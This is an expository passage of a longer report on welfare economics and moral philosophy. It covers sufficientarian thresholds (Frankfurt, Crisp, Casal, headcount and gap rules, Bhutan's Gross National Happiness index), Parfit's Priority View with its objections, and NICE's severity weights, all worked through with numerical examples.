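Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) ran an online experiment with a representative sample of 1,028 people in France to test how well rank weights match public opinion. Participants judged which income distribution in each pair was more unequal, for an imaginary society of identical people.

The researchers first tested the Pigou-Dalton principle, applied to income. If four people have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, moving one unit from the third person to the second gives 1, 3, 4 and 6. Under the principle, this reduces inequality, but participants' answers agreed with it in only 38% of such comparisons. Agreement rose to 62% when everyone richer than a donor also gave and everyone poorer than a recipient also received, as in a change to 2, 3, 4 and 5. Among participants who answered four test questions correctly, the figures were 52% and 67%.

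One possible explanation is that the first transfer leaves the poorest person behind while the person just above them moves ahead. If so, people whose incomes stay the same affect how participants judge a change, contrary to separability.

Aymeric and Magdalou then fitted two types of rule to each participant's choices. One, which they call utilitarian, applies a curve to each income and adds up the results, as Atkinson did. The other weights incomes by rank, with the Gini weights as a special case. The rank-weighted rule fitted better for 70% of participants, and the median participant's weights were very close to the Gini weights.

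Participants disagreed a lot, which the median does not show. The Gini weights favor every Pigou-Dalton transfer, including the ones many participants rejected, and Aymeric and Magdalou find that rules of this type describe individual participants poorly. The question was also about inequality, which is a relation between people, so it is unsurprising that answers depended on rank. Someone could judge that a transfer leaves a society just as unequal and still think it makes the society better. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people mean by inequality than about whether Rick's level should affect what happens to Able and Baker.

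## Thresholds of enough, from Frankfurt in 1987

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that inequality has no moral importance of its own. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the starting point for sufficientarianism, he argued that each person should have enough, and that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter whether some had more than others.

### Having enough and having the same

Frankfurt wrote about money rather than wellbeing. He held that a person has enough money if she is content, or could reasonably be content, with what she has. He suspected that people who object to inequality are usually reacting to poverty, since few of us mind when a comfortable person has much less than a very rich one. Alcantud and colleagues quote a later work in which he says the evil lies "simply in the unmistakable fact that bad lives are bad".

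An egalitarian could answer that equal incomes do the most good anyway, because an extra dollar benefits a poor person more than a rich one. Frankfurt denied that this always holds. When someone has long been saving for something, the dollar that finally lets her buy it may benefit her more than any dollar before it. In his most extreme example, ten people each need 5 units of a resource to survive, and there are only 40 units. If everyone got 4 units, all ten would die, but eight could survive if they got 5 each. Philosophers now call such examples lifeboat cases.

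Some public policy already has this form. Alcantud and colleagues mention two-tier health systems, which provide basic care to everyone and leave people to insure themselves for more. They also cite a 1973 US Supreme Court decision that allowed unequal spending per pupil while acknowledging the importance of an adequate education.

Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) divided sufficientarianism into two claims. The positive thesis is that it matters that people live above some threshold. The negative thesis is that some or all other distributive principles, such as equality or priority for the worse off, no longer apply once people are above it. Much of the later debate is about whether to accept the positive thesis but reject the negative one.

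### Compassion and the super-rich

Roger Crisp defended both theses in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003). He began with an objection to priority weighting. Suppose that raising someone from level 1 to 2 has a moral weight of 100, from 2 to 3 a weight of 99, and so on down to 1 for the step from 100 to 101. Ten people are in pain at level 1, and 15,000 people are at level 98. We can either raise the ten to level 51 or give each of the others an excellent chocolate, which raises them to level 99.

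Relieving the pain of 10 people is worth 3,775 for each person, or 37,750 in total. The chocolates are worth only 3 each but 45,000 in total, so they outweigh the pain relief. Crisp found this unacceptable. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a larger number of chocolates would still have the greater total.

A prioritarian could make each additional recipient count for less when the recipients are well off. Crisp replied with his Beverly Hills case. Ten rich people are at level 80 and 10,000 super-rich people are at 90, and we can give fine wine worth 2 units a head to one of the groups. If extra recipients count for little enough, the ten rich people get the wine, which Crisp thought absurd. He added that even if the groups were equally large, there would be no reason to favour the rich over the super-rich. Priority must therefore end somewhere below level 80.

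To explain why, Crisp imagined an impartial spectator who puts herself in the position of everyone affected. Benevolence makes her care about every benefit, whoever receives it. Compassion makes her care more about people who are badly off, but it stops when they have enough. Crisp concluded that benefits to people below the threshold have absolute priority, unless the benefits are trivial. Below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipients are, the more recipients there are and the larger the benefit is. Above it, nobody has priority, and he thought adding up benefits was a plausible rule there.

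Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, notes that the Beverly Hills case threatens egalitarianism as well as prioritarianism. But the case is a weak objection to a prioritarian with a low inequality-aversion parameter (α). At Layard and Oparina's α of 0.48, a unit for someone at 80 counts only 6% more than a unit for someone at 90, and I doubt anyone can intuitively tell a 6% difference from none. At α = 3 the difference is 42%, and the objection is stronger.

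Crisp's principle also has a surprising result for animals. Suppose the threshold is 5, a contented dog is at level 3 and 1,000 people in considerable pain are at 6. We can either give the dog better biscuits, raising it to 4, or relieve the people's pain, raising them to 20. Only the dog is below the threshold, so the principle requires us to give it the biscuits. Crisp was willing to take this conclusion seriously. He also considered judging each creature's life by a standard suited to it, which would put a contented dog above the threshold.

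### What matters above the line

According to Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Casal concluded that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them. Her central criticism is that although having enough is important, the distribution of everything else may also matter.

Suppose everyone has enough, and a government can raise the money it needs from either people just over the line or billionaires, without pushing anyone below it. The negative thesis provides no reason to prefer taxing the billionaires. A higher line makes this indifference easier to accept, because everyone above it is doing very well. But it also extends absolute priority to people who are already quite well off but still below the line, so a small gain for one of them outweighs any gain to people above it.

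Liam Shields (2017) responds by giving up the negative thesis. He argues that the most promising sufficientarian views hold that our reasons shift at the threshold but don't vanish. On these views, securing enough for people is especially important, and other distributive principles apply to benefits and burdens above that level. Vandamme (2017), in *Why not More Equality?*, describes Shields as agnostic about inequality above the line rather than indifferent to it. This answers Casal's objection, but a planner still needs to know which principles apply above the line before using the view to decide how to share a tax burden.

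*Sufficiency or Priority?* (Benbaji, 2006) describes a weaker view that is easier to write down. People below the line get extra weight, which shrinks continuously to zero as they approach it, and nobody above the line gets any. With the line at 5, a unit of wellbeing could have a weight of 1.8 for someone at level 1, 1.2 for someone at 4 and 1 for everyone at 5 or above. Nobody has absolute priority, so enough chocolates would again outweigh pain relief. Benbaji says Frankfurt and Crisp should not be satisfied with this view.

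Some philosophers add an upper line. The political philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth, a view called limitarianism. Frankfurt later recommended "reducing both poverty and excessive affluence". Ferreira and Savva (2025), in *Having enough and not having too much*, combine a lower and an upper line in a rule that counts the people between them. The axiom that distinguishes this rule from the ordinary headcount is that, starting from some equal distribution, moving one person to either end of the scale makes things worse.

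Under Ferreira and Savva's rule, a rich person's fall below the upper line is exactly as valuable as a poor person's rise above the lower one. They intend the rule for income and wealth, where large fortunes may threaten democracy. It would make little sense for wellbeing, because an exceptionally good life would count as a defect in the outcome.

### The headcount and the axioms behind it

The simplest formula for Frankfurt's view is a headcount of the people who have enough, but it can favour the better-off of two people who are both below the line. If the line is at 5, taking 0.1 from someone at level 1 to lift someone else from 4.9 to 5 counts as an improvement. It would count as one even if the worse-off person lost everything, because the number of people with enough would still rise by one.

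Alcantud and colleagues derive the headcount from four axioms, including separability and a weak requirement that raising people's levels never makes an outcome worse. Another is that there is some level such that everyone being at it is better than one person being below it while all the others share a single level, however high.

The fourth axiom, absolute individual improvement, is more controversial. If one outcome is better than another, raising a person to the highest possible level in the better outcome must not make it the worse of the two, whatever that person's level becomes in the other outcome. Suppose wellbeing runs from 0 to 1. With the line at 0.6, (0.9, 0.2) ranks above (0.3, 0.5) by both headcount and sum. If the first person's levels change to 1 and 0.95, the outcomes become (1, 0.2) and (0.95, 0.5). The axiom requires the first outcome to remain at least as good, although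 it gives the first person only 0.05 more and the second 0.3 less. The sum rule reverses the ranking. Anyone who agrees with that reversal has a reason to reject the headcount, and Alcantud and colleagues say explicitly that readers may use their result this way.

In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Chambers and Ye (2023) derive the headcount rule without assuming a threshold. They rank distributions of goods such as food and clean water. Under their main axiom, if everyone starts with the same goods and a change to Alice's share makes society worse off, no change to Bob's share can offset any of the loss.

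Together with separability, this axiom lets a ranking distinguish at most two conditions, which we can call having enough and not having enough. Suppose it distinguished three conditions, bad, fair and good. Alice and Bob are both in fair condition, and then Alice's becomes bad. By the axiom, improving Bob's condition from fair to good now brings no improvement overall. But the same change would be an improvement if Alice's condition were still fair, so by separability it must also be one when her condition is bad, which is a contradiction. If the ranking also treats everyone alike, it must order outcomes by how many people have enough.

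Chambers and Ye also consider a weaker axiom, on which Bob's gain can make up part of the loss but never all of it. Leximin satisfies this axiom, and when there are two people and the rule must also satisfy separability and equal treatment, only leximin-type rules do. This result makes the headcount look less like a moderate alternative to leximin, since both give absolute priority in this case to the person who has fallen behind. The difference is that the headcount recognizes only two levels.

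### Counting the gaps

A planner who minimizes the total gap below the line has no reason to take 0.1 from the person at level 1, because the total shortfall is 4.1 before and after. But the planner has no reason to help that person first, either. If a unit of resources would raise someone at 1 by 0.5 or someone at 3 by 0.6, the planner gives everything to the person at 3 until they reach the line. Minimizing the total gap applies the sum rule to people below the line, and it neglects anyone there who gains little from each unit of resources.

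Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, formalize something closer to Crisp's view. With a fixed population, a simplified version of their rule is the two-stage rule from the start of the report with a penalty added. Its first stage favours the outcome with the higher value of

the sum, over everyone below z, of g(wᵢ) − g(z) − d

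where z is the line, g is the priority-weighting transformation and d is a fixed penalty for each person below the line. As the penalty grows, the rule comes closer to the headcount.

The version without a penalty protects the person at level 1. If g is the square root, taking 0.1 from them to lift someone from 4.9 to 5 lowers the score from −1.26 to −1.29. This version instead neglects people above the threshold. In one of Crisp's examples, the threshold is 25, and we can raise either one person from 22 to 24 or any number of people from 26 to 100. Absolute priority favours the one person. Crisp accepted this result because he held that compassion applies to that person and not to the others.

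People below the line can therefore absorb resources much as the worst off do under leximin. If treatment helps some of them slightly without bringing them up to the line, the rule requires all spending that benefits only people above the line to go to them instead. The rule does have a stopping point that leximin lacks in this situation, because taking more from the others counts as a loss once they have fallen to the line.

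When the population can vary, the rule also limits the critical level, which is the level at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Bossert and colleagues show that it can't lie below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the critical level is 2. By absolute priority, (5, 3) is better than (9, 9, 2), because the only person below the threshold is better off. Adding a person at 2 makes no difference, so (9, 9, 2) is as good as (9, 9). Therefore (5, 3) is better than (9, 9), which violates strong Pareto.

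Under their rule, adding a person below the threshold therefore always makes the outcome worse. If the threshold is above the level of a neutral life, this is true even of people whose lives would be good for them, and no number of additional excellent lives can compensate. This is a strong reason to set a low threshold when a policy affects who will exist.

Researchers have also begun to apply these rules to uncertain prospects, as Adler, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga did in a 2023 working paper, *Ex-post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*. Basili and colleagues point out that most of the axiomatic work, including 2025 and 2026 articles by the same four people, refers to a threshold in the axioms themselves. Such results show what follows if there is a threshold, but they can't persuade anyone who doubts that there is one.

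### Lifeboats and prospect utilitarianism

Hun Chung argued in 2017 that sufficientarians could get most of what they want from a version of utilitarianism. His theory, prospect utilitarianism, borrows the shape of its utility function from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychology of risk. Each extra unit of resources adds more utility than the one before until a person reaches the threshold, and less after that. Losses below the threshold also count for more than equal gains above it. The theory adds up everyone's utility.

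For example, with the threshold at 5, a person with x units could have a utility of

−2√(5 − x) if x is below 5

√(x − 5) if x is 5 or more

In Frankfurt's case, giving each of the ten people 4 units produces a total utility of −20. Giving eight people 5 units and two people nothing produces about −8.9, so under prospect utilitarianism it is better to save the eight. The utility function has no jump at the threshold, so it avoids the discontinuity that Cato and Chung object to in sufficientarianism. It also gives little weight to differences between the rich and the super-rich, because extra resources add little utility at the top.

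Priority-weighted rules applied to the units themselves divide the 40 units equally, and so does the two-stage rule without a penalty. The philosopher Ben Davies replied to Chung that such rules can save the eight by counting how much people benefit from reaching the threshold. Cato and Chung show that this requires something like the penalty d. With square roots, d has to be above about 0.26.

But a penalty as large as 0.3 also brings back the headcount's fault. Under the two-stage rule, it would be better to take 0.1 from someone at level 1 to lift another person from 4.9 to 5. The same is true under prospect utilitarianism, and with the function above it would even be better to take everything the worse-off person has. The next table treats units of resources as levels, sets the line at 5, and uses a penalty of 0.3 for rules that have one.

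| Rule | Take 0.1 from someone at 1 to lift another from 4.9 to 5? | Ten people, 40 units | A gain of 0.01 for one person at 4, or of 4 each for 1,000 people at 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | yes | eight get 5 | tie |
| Total gap | tie | tie | the one person |
| Two-stage, no penalty | no | everyone gets 4 | the one person |
| Two-stage, with penalty | yes | eight get 5 | the one person |
| Prospect utilitarianism | yes | eight get 5 | the 1,000 people |

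None of these rules both saves the eight and protects the person at level 1. Much of this apparent dilemma comes from treating units of medicine as levels of wellbeing. Someone with 4 units dies, just like someone with none. Suppose that dying now leaves a person with a lifetime wellbeing of 2 and surviving raises it to 8. Equal shares then leave all ten people at 2, while unequal shares leave eight at 8 and two at 2. The second outcome is better for eight people and worse for nobody, so every rule that satisfies strong Pareto, including leximin, ranks it higher.

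Lifeboat cases are therefore a good argument against equal shares of resources, but a poor one against giving priority to people with low wellbeing. They are harder if a partial dose does some good, such as adding a few months of life, because equal shares then help the two people who would otherwise get nothing. Cato doesn't regard saving some people as the right answer in these cases.

The same point applies to Lasse Nielsen's argument that justice changes abruptly at the threshold because values such as autonomy have a limit, beyond which a person can't have more of them. Cato and Chung reply that a limit doesn't explain an abrupt change. If autonomy rises steadily with resources until it reaches its maximum, someone just short of the maximum is almost fully autonomous. A jump needs a further reason, as when a medicine works only if the full dose is taken. Where there is such a reason,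 the person's wellbeing level should already reflect it, so the rule doesn't have to add a second jump.

### Who decides what is enough

A single sharp threshold makes the ranking of outcomes depend heavily on a number that nobody can fix precisely. Cato (2024), in *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*, suggests using a range of thresholds instead. One outcome is then better than another only if it leaves fewer people below each threshold in the range.

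Suppose two people can have wellbeing levels of (9, 10,000) or (11, 11). With a single line at 10, the headcount rule ranks the second outcome higher, although one person loses 9,989 units so that the other can gain 2. With a range of lines from 10 to 50, the two outcomes are incomparable, because the second has fewer people below a line at 10 but the first has fewer below a line at 20. An outcome of (51, 51) would still be better than (9, 10,000). The poorer person's gain overrides the richer person's loss only if it lifts the poorer person across the whole range.

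The range also prevents the worst reversals of priority. If it runs from 4 to 6, taking from someone at level 1 to lift another person from 4.9 to 5 no longer counts as an improvement. But the rule often gives no answer. In the original four-person example, C has the fewest people below a line at 4, and D has the fewest below a line at 5. A range from 4 to 5 therefore doesn't rank C against D, and someone has to choose between them on other grounds.

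People could also vote on the line. Basili and colleagues study how to do this without giving anyone a reason to misreport their view. Suppose five voters favour lines at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each likes a line less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the group adopts the average, the line is 5.2. The voter who favours 8 can raise it to 5.6 by claiming to favour 10.

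Majority voting produces the middle line, 5, since any other line would lose to it. The voter who favours 8 can't raise the result by exaggerating, because 5 remains in the middle, and claiming to favour a line below 5 could only move the result further from 8. Nobody else can gain by misreporting either.

Basili and colleagues extend this to several dimensions of life. In their framework, a threshold is a list of minimum combinations, such as good health with six years of schooling or fair health with ten, and anyone who reaches at least one has enough. They prove that some voting methods, including simple majority when the number of voters is odd, respect unanimous opinions and reward honest reporting when preferences are suitably single-peaked.

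Majority voting on combinations also gives coherent results. Anyone who accepts one combination as enough must also accept a better one, so the better one gets at least as many votes. The majority can't approve fair health with ten years of schooling while rejecting good health with ten years.

Voting on the line is a useful answer to the charge that any line is arbitrary, but voters can have selfish reasons for their honest preferences. Taxpayers, for example, may favour a low line because a high one would cost them money. Children and future people also have no vote unless someone votes on their behalf, and a majority in good health may set a line that ignores the needs of disabled people. Selfishness would have less influence if people voted without knowing their own position, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did when they chose a guaranteed floor.

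### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index

Bhutan has built thresholds into its official measure of progress. Its 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for pursuing Gross National Happiness, which the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies measures with a national survey. The index covers nine equally weighted domains, including health, education, time use, living standards and psychological wellbeing. Each of the 33 indicators in these domains has its own sufficiency threshold, such as six years of schooling or eight hours of sleep a night.

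The calculation follows a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed for measuring poverty in several dimensions:

1. Record whether each person reaches the line on each indicator. Going beyond the line earns nothing extra.
2. Add up the weights of the indicators on which the person has enough. Someone with at least 66% counts as happy, and everyone else as "not yet happy".
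3. Multiply the share of people who are not yet happy by the average share of indicators on which they fall short.
4. Subtract the result from 1.

In the 2022 survey, 48.1% of people counted as happy. The other 51.9% fell short on about 42% of the weighted indicators, so the index was

1 − 0.519 × 0.42 = 0.78

or 0.781 before rounding. It had been 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015.

"Happy" here is the researchers' classification, so a contented person with little schooling, poor housing and long working hours may count as not yet happy. Someone who feels miserable can count as happy if she has enough on most of the other indicators.

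The index is more informative than a headcount because it improves when someone who is not yet happy reaches the sufficiency line on any indicator. But it still jumps when a person reaches 66%, because it ignores the remaining shortfalls of people above that point. Household income is one of three equally weighted indicators of living standards, so it makes up 1/27 of the total, or 3.7%. Suppose one person has enough on 63% of the weighted indicators and another on 30%, and we can raise either one's income to the line. The first person would pass 66%, and their recorded shortfall would drop from 37% to zero. The second person's would drop from 70% to 66.3%. Helping the better-off person therefore improves the index ten times as much.

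Each indicator has a similar problem. The index doesn't change when someone with no schooling gets five years of it, but it does when someone with five years gets a sixth. As with the poverty headcount, the easiest way to improve the index is to target people just below the various thresholds.

The published results don't suggest that this has happened on a large scale. Between 2010 and 2022, the share of people with sufficiency in less than half of the weighted indicators fell from 10.4% to 6.4%, which would not have happened if the government had helped only people close to the 66% mark. Most of the index's rise still came from people passing that mark, since the average shortfall of those below it fell only from about 43% to 42%.

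## Parfit's Priority View, 1991, and its critics

A threshold rule gives priority to the worse off only below the threshold, and someone has to decide where that is. In *Equality or Priority?*, which began as a 1991 lecture at the University of Kansas, Parfit defended giving priority to the worse off at every level of wellbeing. A few philosophers and economists had described similar views earlier, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lecture started the modern debate.

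### Nagel's two children

Parfit starts from a choice that the philosopher Thomas Nagel had imagined. Nagel has two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the first child would gain much more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Parfit gives the children these levels:

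| | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The sum rule favors moving to the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this.

Choosing the city requires giving strong priority to the worse off. The second child gains 1 unit in the city and the first child loses 5, so each unit must count more than five times as much for the second child as for the first. The next table shows the equally distributed equivalents under the isoelastic rule.

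| α | City | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 12.0 |

The city wins only if α is above about 1.9. Layard and Oparina's survey estimate of 0.48 would send the family to the suburb.

Parfit warned that such figures suggest a false precision. He meant them to show only that the choice matters much more to the first child and that the second is much worse off either way. If we subtract 8 from every level, both facts remain true, but the city becomes the better choice once α exceeds about 0.7. Readers who feel sure that the family should choose the city may be picturing a second child whose life is barely worth living.

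### The levelling-down objection

Someone might choose the city because they think inequality is bad in itself, and the gap between the children is 10 there and 16 in the suburb. Hardly anyone cares about equality alone, since that would make it just as good for everyone to be equally miserable as equally happy. Egalitarians therefore usually also think it is better if people are better off, and they weigh the two values against each other.

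Parfit's objection, which he called the levelling-down objection, is that if inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be good in one respect, however it happens. Suppose half of all people can see and the other half are blind. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality without helping anyone. An egalitarian can say this would be terrible overall, but has to admit that it would be better in one respect. Many people find even that absurd.

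Egalitarians can avoid the levelling-down objection by saying that inequality is unjust only when somebody wrongly brings it about. But then they have no grounds for calling the inequality unjust in Parfit's Divided World, where half of humanity is at level 100, half is at 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. Nobody has done anything wrong there, so someone who still thinks it would be better for everyone to be at 145 needs a reason other than injustice.

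Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, is that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone at 100 matters just as much whether or not anyone is at 200. Under the isoelastic rule, everyone at 145 is better than the Divided World if α is above about 0.6.

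On the Priority View, blinding the sighted is not better in any respect, because it only makes people worse off. The view also needs just one principle, whereas egalitarians must balance two. But Parfit offered no formula for how much priority to give the worse off and said that we must use our judgement.

Larry Temkin replies that the levelling-down objection depends on the hidden assumption that one outcome can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejects this assumption because of cases like this one. A woman can conceive now and have a child whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and have a different child with a happy life. Waiting seems better, even though the first child would not have been better off if she had waited, because that child would never have existed.

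Temkin's positive view is about fairness between people. In his account, people have a complaint when they are worse off than others in the same outcome. This makes wellbeing levels of (1, 1, 5, 5) better in one respect than (3, 7, 10, 15), since the largest gap is 4 instead of 12. The philosopher Nils Holtug uses this pair to argue that the objection doesn't need the hidden assumption. Everyone is worse off in the more equal outcome, and it is hard to see what the people at the bottom gain by being closer to the others.

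This is a good reply to people who object to inequality because they care about the worst off, but it won't persuade someone who thinks fairness matters even when it benefits nobody. Both can still agree about which outcome is better, because most egalitarians also rank (3, 7, 10, 15) higher overall.

### From a principle to a formula

Parfit's remarks correspond closely to three of the conditions introduced at the start. Giving more weight to benefits for the worse off leads to the Pigou-Dalton principle. His altitude comparison expresses separability. His claim that wellbeing has "diminishing marginal moral importance" suggests a smooth scale of value, and so continuity. Only priority-weighted sums satisfy these three conditions together with strong Pareto and anonymity.

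One way to see why is to compare one person's gains with another's fixed loss. Suppose Rick falls from 4 to 1. The rise for Able that would exactly make up for this might be from 1 to 4, from 4 to 9, or from 9 to 16.

Separability means these answers don't depend on how well off anyone else is, and anonymity means they are the same for Baker as for Able. We can therefore give each of these steps one point, wherever it occurs and whoever takes it, and steps worth the same number of points cancel out. We then rank outcomes by adding up everyone's points. Shorter rods give fractions of a point for the levels in between.

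Continuity guarantees that some gain to one person will exactly make up for a small enough loss to another. Leximin gives no such guarantee. If Rick is the worst off, no gain to Able makes up for even the slightest loss to Rick.

The Pigou-Dalton principle then requires the steps to get longer. Here they are 3, 5 and 7 units long, which gives the square-root rule. If the second step ran only from 4 to 7, a person at 7 could give 3 units to a person at 1, and both would end up at 4. The giver would lose a point and the recipient would gain one, so the total would stay the same, although the transfer is an improvement under the principle.

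Someone who rejects continuity doesn't have to accept leximin. For example, a rule could add up the square roots of people's wellbeing levels and use a different transformation only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has yet examined how attractive such rules are. In practice they would hardly differ from the square-root rule, because exact ties are rare.

### Claims to an outcome

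Utilitarians accept separability and continuity, so their dispute with prioritarians is about the Pigou-Dalton principle. Adler defends this principle, as he does separability, with the idea that each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. Suppose a transfer would take 3 units of wellbeing from Iris, who is better off, and give them to Juan. Iris has a claim against the transfer and Juan has a claim to it. They have the same amount at stake, so if people's levels of wellbeing affect the strength of their claims at all, Juan's is stronger.

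A utilitarian can answer that only the amount at stake matters, so in a conflict between two people, the better outcome is the one that favours whoever has more to gain or lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this condition leads to the sum rule. Adler's argument therefore clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. It also doesn't determine where Nagel should live, because the first child has five times as much at stake, and the argument doesn't show how much a low level of wellbeing should count against that.

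### Whether equality and priority give different rankings

Any rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, the Pigou-Dalton principle and continuity can take the form

total wellbeing − inequality

for some measure of inequality. This result covers every priority-weighted rule. With the isoelastic rule, the measure is the number of people times the gap between the mean and the equally distributed equivalent. At α = 2, this comes to 3.3 units in the city and 7.5 in the suburb. An egalitarian can therefore say that the suburb has 4 more units of wellbeing but 4.2 more units of inequality, and choose the city just as the prioritarian does.

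In *Equality versus Priority*, Fleurbaey (2015) concludes that we should separate people's reasons for a ranking from the ranking itself, since some egalitarians and prioritarians may rank outcomes identically. In *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, Enflo (2022) goes further and argues that the two camps can always use the same measures. If two people have wellbeing levels of 5 and 8 and we can raise either by 1, both camps prefer (6, 8) to (5, 9), prioritarians because the benefit goes to the worse-off person and egalitarians because the total is the same and the gap is smaller.

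An egalitarian could object that the quantity subtracted above isn't really inequality. If both children in the city gained 100 units, the gap between them would still be 10, but the measure would fall from 3.3 to 0.4. Under the Kolm-Pollak rule, which is also priority-weighted, the measure would stay the same.

Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, argues that prioritarians and egalitarians must sometimes disagree, and describes two alternatives that prioritarians must rank as equal and egalitarians must not. Fleurbaey examines an example of Broome's that involves risk, and risk raises separate problems for prioritarians. When the outcomes are certain, Fleurbaey's conclusion seems right. In that case, a planner can choose a rule without deciding whether inequality is bad in itself, but must decide whether to accept separability, and a dislike of inequality gives little reason to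 accept it.

### Broome's doubt about the scale

Broome also doubts that the Priority View makes sense as an alternative to utilitarianism. We could call a prioritarian's transformed numbers "wellbeing", and the prioritarian would then be a utilitarian who uses a different scale.

At α = 2, for example, we can replace each level w with 100 − 100/w. The children's levels become 95 and 90 in the city, and 96 and 88.9 in the suburb. Their plain sum is slightly higher in the city, at 185 compared with 184.9.

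However, the new scale also changes Nagel's example. Nagel stipulated that the first child had much more at stake, but on this scale the second child gains 1.1 units from the city and the first child loses only 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Broome along these lines. The two scales rank the gains differently, and we should choose a scale because it measures wellbeing plausibly, not adjust it to produce the moral ranking we want.

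The reply succeeds if we can compare the sizes of gains before deciding how much they matter morally. Parfit assumed that we can, and said that some of his questions would make no sense otherwise. Broome's own account of the size of a gain, which relies on Harsanyi's theorem, doesn't allow this comparison. The objection is therefore most serious for prioritarians who can't say how they would measure wellbeing.

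### Huemer's Pareto argument

Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, argues against both views by comparing three possible worlds:

- In A, a million people are at level 101.
- In A+, the same people are at 102, and another million are at 1, with lives just worth living.
- In B, all two million people from A+ are at 50.

A+ seems better than A, because it is better for the first million people and gives the others lives they would be glad to have. A seems better than B, because it has a higher total and average, and neither contains any inequality. If "better than" is transitive, A+ must be better than B. But nearly every prioritarian prefers B, which contains the same people as A+, with a total only 3% lower and half the people far better off. The isoelastic rule ranks B above A+ whenever α is above about 0.045.

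Prioritarians must therefore reject one of the steps. Which one they reject depends on how they extend their rule to populations of different sizes. The scores below use square roots and are in millions, except in the last row.

| Version of the rule | A | A+ | B | Step it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10.05 | 11.10 | 14.14 | A is better than B |
| Sum with a critical level of 25 | 5.05 | 1.10 | 4.14 | A+ is better than A |
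| Average | 10.05 | 5.55 | 7.07 | A+ is better than A |

Huemer anticipates the first response and says that it begs the question. The claim that A is better than B is plausible to people who have never thought about priority, and he finds that the major theories of population ethics agree with it or don't oppose it. But none of the eight theories he reviews gives extra weight to benefits at low levels of wellbeing, so their agreement is weak evidence against prioritarianism.

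Preferring two million people at 50 to one million at 101 is also not obviously absurd, but the same rule has much worse implications. With square roots, it ranks 1,001 people at level 1 above 100 people at level 100, although the larger group has only about a tenth as much total wellbeing. Holtug calls this kind of conclusion "super-repugnant" because even the sum rule doesn't imply it.

A critical level avoids this, but it implies that benefiting everyone who already exists and adding a million lives worth living can make things worse. Parfit later suggested using the Priority View only when the same people exist in every outcome, and other principles in other cases. This doesn't answer Huemer, because if those other principles rank A+ above A and A above B, then A+ must still rank above B by transitivity.

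Huemer's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single priority-weighted rule for all populations. It is a much smaller problem for a planner with a fixed population, because both steps that prioritarians might reject involve adding or removing people. Utilitarians face such problems too, since the sum rule also implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Whom the rule can still neglect

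Parfit says explicitly that, on the Priority View, large enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh benefits to the worse off. At α = 2, the city is narrowly the better choice for the family. But if the second child has two healthy siblings instead of one, and both would gain as much from the suburb as the first child does, the suburb is better. At α = 3 it takes three healthy siblings to make the suburb better, and at α = 5 it takes fifteen.

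Life satisfaction surveys sometimes produce values of α that give the worst off less protection. With Layard and Oparina's value of 0.48, raising two people from 9 to 10 outweighs halving the wellbeing of someone at level 1. At α = 2, more than 90 people would have to gain that much to outweigh the same loss. At any finite α, enough of these gains would outweigh it.

### Severity weights for medicines in England

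The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether medicines are good value for England's health service, gives extra weight to benefits for severely ill patients. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the same kind of unit as in the Dutch survey. NICE introduced the weights in 2022, replacing a rule that favoured treatments for people near the end of life.

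NICE estimates how many QALYs patients can expect under existing care and compares this with how many other people of the same age and sex can expect. The weight depends on the number or proportion of QALYs the patients stand to lose, whichever gives the higher weight.

| Future QALYs lost | Proportion lost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 12 | Less than 85% | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
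| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

These weights express a fairly mild priority. Nagel's second child would need a weight of more than 5, and the highest here is 1.7.

The steps also produce abrupt changes. Suppose people of a certain age can expect 10 more QALYs. A patient who can expect only 0.5 has lost 95% and gets a weight of 1.7, while one who can expect 0.6 has lost 94% and gets 1.2. In April 2026, the standard limit on what a medicine may cost rose to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY (NICE, 2026). A medicine that costs £50,000 per QALY costs about £29,400 per weighted QALY for the first patient and £41,700 for the second. NICE could therefore find it good value for the first and too expensive for the second, whereas a priority-weighted rule would treat the two patients almost alike.

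NICE's weights also depend on what it means to be worse off. Parfit distinguished between being worse off over a whole life, being worse off now, and having more urgent needs. He asked whether we should treat a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich or pay for seaside holidays for the poor, assuming the holidays would bring the greater benefit. Choosing the treatment gives priority to urgent needs, a view Parfit set aside because it can favour people who are better off overall.

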